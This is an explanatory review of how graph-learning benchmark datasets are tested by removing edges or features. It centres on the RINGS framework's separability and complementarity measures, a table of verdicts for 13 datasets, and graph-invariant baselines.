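Brigato and colleagues urge researchers to find more datasets like MotorImagery, on which models differ substantially. Choosing datasets for that reason alone would be risky, because a single dataset can dominate an average. MotorImagery accounted for most of iTransformer's lead in average error. A team that wants to test whether models can use links between channels could instead set a minimum Granger score and choose its datasets before training any models.

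## Testing graph datasets by removing part of their information

Graph datasets list the links between nodes, whereas forecasting researchers need a test such as Granger causality to find out whether series are linked. Even so, a model may be able to solve a graph task without the links.

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node usually has features, which are numbers that describe it, such as the atom's element and charge. In a process called message passing, a graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours, so information spreads along the edges. To classify a whole graph, for example by whether a molecule blocks HIV, the network typically adds up the updated numbers for all the nodes and bases its prediction on the total.

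### Models that ignore the edges

The simplest check is to remove the edges and see whether accuracy falls. *Application of Graph Neural Networks and graph descriptors for graph classification* (2022) describes a baseline of this kind, in which a small network transforms each node's features separately and a second small network classifies the graph from the sum of the results. A version for chemistry starts from a count of the atoms of each element. Its input can show that a molecule contains six carbons and an oxygen, but not which atoms are bonded to each other.

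Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, found that none of the graph networks they tested beat a baseline that ignored the graph's connections on three sets of protein graphs, DD, Proteins and Enzymes. They warned against reading much into small gains on these datasets, because random starting weights could easily cause them. *On Graph Classification Networks, Datasets and Baselines* (2019) reported that several very simple models, including a plain fully connected network, outperformed most earlier methods.

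*A simple yet effective baseline for non-attributed graph classification* (Cai and Wang, 2018) covers the opposite case, graphs with no features. A simple summary of each graph's structure did about as well as the best graph networks of the time. The edges mattered on those datasets, but using them did not require a graph network.

It is hard to tell whether such results are due to the networks or the datasets. Errica and colleagues thought that the networks could not yet exploit the structure fully, since chemists know that a molecule's structure affects its properties. But the edges in a particular dataset may have little to do with its labels. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2023) showed that useless edges can even do harm, because graph networks tend to use edges even when ignoring them would give better results. Even unlimited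 training data would not guarantee that the networks learn to ignore them.

*Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due to Poor Benchmarks* (2025) attributes the lack of useful general-purpose graph models to weak benchmarks and recommends that researchers work more closely with experts in the fields that supply the data.

### What RINGS removes

*No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) extended the edge-free baseline into a general method for testing datasets, called RINGS (Relevant Information in Node features and Graph Structure). Under RINGS, a good dataset's structure and features must contain complementary information that is relevant to the task.

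They found this requirement hard to measure directly, so they split it into two conditions. The structure and features must both be relevant to the task, and must differ from each other. A dataset can meet both conditions and still fail the requirement. For example, the features might contain one number that repeats what the edges reveal about the label, and another that is new but irrelevant.

To test the conditions, they alter either the edges or the features and leave the other alone. They call each alteration a mode perturbation.

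| Version | Change to the edges | Change to the features |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Remove every edge | Replace all features with zeros |
| Complete | Join every pair of nodes | Give each node its own unique label |
| Random | Draw new edges at random | Replace the features with random numbers |

Each of these changes leaves some information in the graphs. The number of nodes stays the same, and a network that sums values over the nodes can detect it. In five of the tested datasets, the only node feature is the number of edges the node has. Removing the edges doesn't remove these counts, so the "empty" version still contains some of the structure.

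### Performance separability

The test for relevance, called performance separability, checks whether networks do reliably better on the original data than on the altered versions. Coupette and colleagues used the graph networks GCN, GAT and GIN. GIN adds up the neighbours' numbers instead of averaging them. They tuned each network separately on every version of every dataset, trying 32 combinations of settings with two seeds each. They left out the version with all-zero features because the networks couldn't learn from it. For each remaining version, they took the best of the three networks and compared its scores over 100 runs with different splits and seeds.

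The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

KS = the largest value of |F(x) − G(x)| over all scores x

F(x) is the share of runs on one version that score x or less, and G(x) is the same share for the other version. If 10 of 100 runs on the original data score 0.75 or less, and 70 of 100 runs on the data without edges do, the gap between F(0.75) and G(0.75) is 0.6.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the gap. It pools the 200 scores, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and recalculates the statistic, repeating this 10,000 times. The two versions are separable if fewer than 1 per cent of the splits produce a gap as large as the real one, with the threshold lowered to allow for the number of comparisons on each dataset.

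A graph's structure counts as informative if the original dataset beats all three versions with altered edges, and its features count as informative if the original beats the versions with unique and random features.

"Uninformative" is a misleading name for the other outcome. Suppose every active molecule in a dataset contains both a ring and a chlorine atom, and no inactive molecule contains either. A network could classify every molecule correctly from the edges alone or from the features alone. Removing just one of them wouldn't reduce its accuracy, so both would count as uninformative, when the result shows only that the network doesn't need both.

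The test also measures how reliable a difference is, not how large. On MolHIV, a set of about 41,000 molecules, the best accuracy was 0.968 on the original data and 0.966 with every pair of atoms joined, and this counts as a win for the original. The gap in AUC is much clearer, at 0.777 to 0.696, and AUC is more useful here because nearly all the molecules are inactive. The 100 runs reuse the same graphs, so a small difference that is consistent across runs might not hold for new molecules.

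### Mode complementarity

The second measure needs no labels and no trained model. It compares how far apart the nodes are in the graph with how far apart their features are. The program calculates both distances for every pair of nodes and divides each set by its largest value, so that both run from 0 to 1. With n nodes, the mode complementarity is the average difference:

complementarity = Σ |graph distance − feature distance| / (n² − n)

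The sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction.

If graph distance is the number of edges on the shortest path, three nodes in a row, A–B–C, have distances of 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. Dividing by the largest distance gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

| Features of A, B, C | A to B | B to C | A to C | Differences from the graph | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
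| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2/3 |

In the first row, the features repeat information already in the graph. In the last row, the two nodes with equal features are the ones furthest apart in the graph.

Coupette and colleagues use diffusion distance instead of shortest paths. Roughly, two nodes are close if information starting from each would spread to the same parts of the graph in a set number of steps. For the features, they use straight-line distance.

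High complementarity is not enough to make a dataset good. If all three nodes are joined to each other and have identical features, every graph distance is 1 and every feature distance is 0. The complementarity is then 1, the highest possible value, although neither source distinguishes any node from another. Coupette and colleagues therefore add a measure called mode diversity. If m is the average distance within one source, after division by the largest:

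diversity = 1 − |1 − 2m|

This is 0 when all the nodes coincide or are equally far apart, and 1 when the average distance is 0.5. In the triangle with identical features, both diversities are 0. However, a high value doesn't require rich data, since a large graph in which half the nodes have the feature 0 and half have the feature 1 scores close to 1.

### Which datasets passed

Coupette and colleagues tested 13 popular datasets for classifying whole graphs. AIDS, MolHIV, MUTAG and NCI1 contain small molecules, and DD, Enzymes, Proteins and Peptides contain larger biological ones. COLLAB records which physicists wrote papers together, the IMDB datasets record which actors appeared in the same films, and the Reddit datasets record who replied to whom. In the table, "mixed" means that accuracy and AUC led to different conclusions.

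| Dataset | Structure informative | Features informative | Structural diversity | Feature diversity | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolHIV | Yes | Yes | 0.55 | 0.69 | Keep |
| NCI1 | Yes | Yes | 0.56 | 0.78 | Keep |
| Peptides | Mixed | Yes | 0.61 | 0.71 | Keep |
| AIDS | No | No | 0.52 | 0.81 | Realign |
| DD | No | No | 0.62 | 0.13 | Realign |
| MUTAG | Mixed | No | 0.51 | 0.76 | Realign |
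| Reddit-B | No | No | 0.71 | 0.80 | Realign |
| Reddit-M | No | No | 0.72 | 0.85 | Realign |
| Enzymes | No | Yes | 0.38 | 0.66 | Deprecate |
| Proteins | No | No | 0.36 | 0.76 | Deprecate |
| COLLAB | Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 0.27 | Deprecate |
| IMDB-B | Mixed | Mixed | 0.18 | 0.55 | Deprecate |
| IMDB-M | Mixed | Yes | 0.09 | 0.30 | Deprecate |

"Realign" means that the graphs are varied enough to be useful but need a different task or a better representation. "Deprecate" means that researchers should stop using the dataset as a benchmark.

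Models scored higher on some altered versions than on the real data. On Enzymes, removing the edges raised the best accuracy from 0.572 to 0.615, which agrees with the edge-free result from 2019. On DD, replacing the real edges with random ones raised it from 0.691 to 0.767, so the network was not learning much from the real edges.

Coupette and colleagues' rejection of COLLAB is harder to accept. The dataset passed the relevance test completely, with an accuracy of 0.827 on the original data and at most 0.798 on any altered version. They reject it because its graphs vary little. Each graph shows a single physicist and that person's co-authors, so no two people are more than two steps apart. That is a good reason to doubt that COLLAB can test whether a network handles complicated structure, but COLLAB remains a fair test of whether a network uses the edges at all.

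Peptides, by contrast, stays on the list, although joining every pair of atoms raised its AUC from 0.591 to 0.596. It comes from the Long-Range Graph Benchmark, where better tuning closed the gap between older graph networks and Transformers on the peptide data. A dataset can therefore require both structure and features without separating the architectures that people want to compare.

### How independent the measures are

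Coupette and colleagues acknowledge that performance separability still depends partly on what the models can do. All three of their networks use message passing and have three layers. If the edges contain a pattern that only a graph Transformer can detect, the dataset will fail the test, and researchers may discard data on which the Transformer would have outperformed the other networks. The test doesn't obviously favour GCN over GAT, because it measures how much the best performance drops when information is removed, regardless of which network achieves it.

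Ordinary training problems can also affect the verdict on a dataset. On the original Proteins data, GIN had the best accuracy, 0.603, barely better than calling every protein an enzyme, which would be right about 59 per cent of the time. But its AUC was 0.782, so it had learned to rank the proteins fairly well and probably had a bad cut-off between the classes. Giving each node a unique label raised the best accuracy to 0.723 but lowered the best AUC to 0.758. The 12-point gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the dataset. Proteins still fails on AUC, because none of the versions are separable by that measure.

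Mode complementarity avoids these problems because it involves no training. However, Coupette and colleagues chose diffusion distance to approximate what graph-learning methods compute, so the measure evaluates a dataset in terms of message passing. This matters little when comparing GCN with GAT, but more when comparing either with a model that doesn't pass messages.

Complementarity also depends strongly on the number of diffusion steps. With one step, DD has an average complementarity of 0.33, the second lowest of the 13 datasets. With ten steps it has 0.80, the highest, while Enzymes falls from 0.49 to 0.26. Anyone who sets a pass mark for complementarity therefore has to state the number of steps, and no number is obviously correct.

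Ignoring the task also has a drawback, because the measure can't distinguish useful differences from noise. Replacing the edges in Peptides with random ones noticeably raised its complementarity, while the best AUC fell from 0.591 to 0.580. IMDB-M has the highest one-step complementarity, at 0.73, but its graphs have on average 77 per cent of all possible edges, so many of them resemble the uninformative triangle.

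Coupette and colleagues defend the measure by reporting that versions of a dataset with higher complementarity generally gave better results. The correlation with AUC was 0.71 for Peptides and 0.61 for MolHIV, but close to zero for Proteins and negative for DD and Reddit-M. Changing the diffusion steps changes the complementarity but not the AUC, so each correlation rests on at most six different AUC values, one for each version. The correlations are also between versions of the same dataset, so they don't show that a dataset with high complementarity is a better benchmark than one with low complementarity.

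The measure is most useful as a quick warning. Low complementarity suggests that structure and features overlap, and low diversity suggests that one of them carries little information. The accompanying software, AIDOS Lab's *RINGS* (2025), lets a team check both before tuning any network.

### A baseline without a graph network

Testing the structure with a different kind of model can reduce the dependence on graph networks. Von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026) did this on 26 datasets in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*. Rieck also co-created RINGS.

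A graph invariant is a number that describes a graph's shape and doesn't depend on how anyone labels the nodes. One example is the Wiener index, the sum of the shortest-path distances between all pairs of nodes. It is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for three nodes in a row and 3 for a triangle. The team gave XGBoost, the decision-tree method, several descriptions of each graph:

- the sum of the node features, which ignores how the nodes are connected;
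- sums of features after passing them along the edges, with no training;
- a large set of invariants, or a subset of four;
- combinations of features and invariants.

If adding invariants to the features brings no gain, they conclude that structure probably plays only a marginal role and that the dataset may not be suitable for testing graph models. On BACE, a set of molecules, the plain sum of features did as well as passed-along features with invariants, but on QM9, another set of molecules, the invariants helped a lot.

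The combination of passed-along features and invariants was not significantly worse than the best published method on three groups of benchmarks. On new datasets about maximum flow through a network, it beat every reported model by a wide margin. Von Moos and colleagues point out that the published scores come from other teams, so some of those models may have been poorly tuned. Even so, an architecture that loses to decision trees on a graph dataset has not yet been shown to use the graph well.

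The four invariants also distinguished 292 of 400 difficult pairs of graphs, as many as the full set, but gave worse predictions on real tasks. Designers often promote a new graph network by showing that it can distinguish more graphs, but this result suggests that this ability is a poor guide to performance.

The baseline also misses some structural information. Pyridazine and pyrazine are both rings of four carbon atoms and two nitrogen atoms, with the nitrogens next to each other in pyridazine and opposite each other in pyrazine. If we leave out the hydrogens, the two graphs have the same shape, so all their invariants match. The sums of their features also match, even after passing the features along the edges, because every atom has two neighbours. An ordinary graph network can tell the molecules apart by checking whether a nitrogen has a nitrogen neighbour. The baseline could therefore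 make structure seem irrelevant in a dataset that depends on such arrangements. The random-edge test in RINGS would be more likely to detect this dependence, so the two methods work better together.

In easier cases, simple descriptions of the graphs' shape can show whether their structure is useful. When researchers turn the photographs in CIFAR-10 into grids of pixels, every graph has the same structure, so structure alone can't separate the classes. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) recommends checking the depth and clustering of graphs before using a graph network, and adding message passing only if there is evidence that the structure helps.

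### Tasks about single nodes

RINGS has so far covered tasks about whole graphs. In Cora and similar datasets, a network instead classifies the nodes of one large graph, and many of those nodes have known labels. *Cross-Modality Learning on Heavily Noisy Attributed Graphs* (2026) uses those labels to compare the edges and the node features directly. It calculates the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. It then links each node to the nodes with the most similar features and calculates the same share for those links. Finally, it subtracts the second share from the first. If the shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the difference is +0.2, and the edges are the better guide to the labels.

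Unlike complementarity, this measure takes the task into account without training a network. But it assumes that useful links join nodes of the same class. In a graph where every edge joins a buyer to a seller, the edges would score zero, even though knowing one person's role would reveal the other's.

Removing information can also be a poor test if models perform well without most of it. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) examines networks designed to handle missing node features. Researchers usually test them by deleting feature entries from datasets such as Cora. Cora's features record which words a paper contains, and 98.7 per cent of the entries are already zero. Existing methods kept performing well until more than 90 per cent of the entries were deleted, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish between them. On new datasets with few zeros,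 some methods that had looked robust failed.

Ferrini and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much information about the labels the deletions can destroy, and that limit shrinks as the share of zeros grows. For Cora with half the entries missing, the limit is about 190,000 bits. The labels of Cora's 2,708 papers, in seven classes, contain at most about 7,600 bits, so the theorem can't explain why the methods did so well there, and the real evidence comes from the experiments.

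### Images with text

Researchers can easily test other kinds of datasets by removing one source of information. For a set of questions about pictures, a team could swap the pictures at random, retrain its models and see whether accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the questions don't test vision. *DatBench* already screens individual questions in a similar way.

*Multimodal Graph Learning* (2026), a survey of graphs whose nodes carry both text and images, recommends testing models with text only, with images only and with both. It also recommends strong baselines that use the same text and image features without the edges, and artificial datasets in which researchers know exactly how the sources depend on each other. Knowing these dependencies would help researchers check measures like complementarity.

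Complementarity itself is harder to transfer. A graph supplies a distance between nodes without any training, but there is no equally simple way to measure how similar two photographs or two captions are. In practice, a team would use a pretrained model to turn each photograph and caption into a list of numbers and compare those, so the result would depend on the model. If its developers had trained it to match pictures with their captions, the distances between photographs would tend to agree with those between captions, and the dataset would look more redundant than it is.
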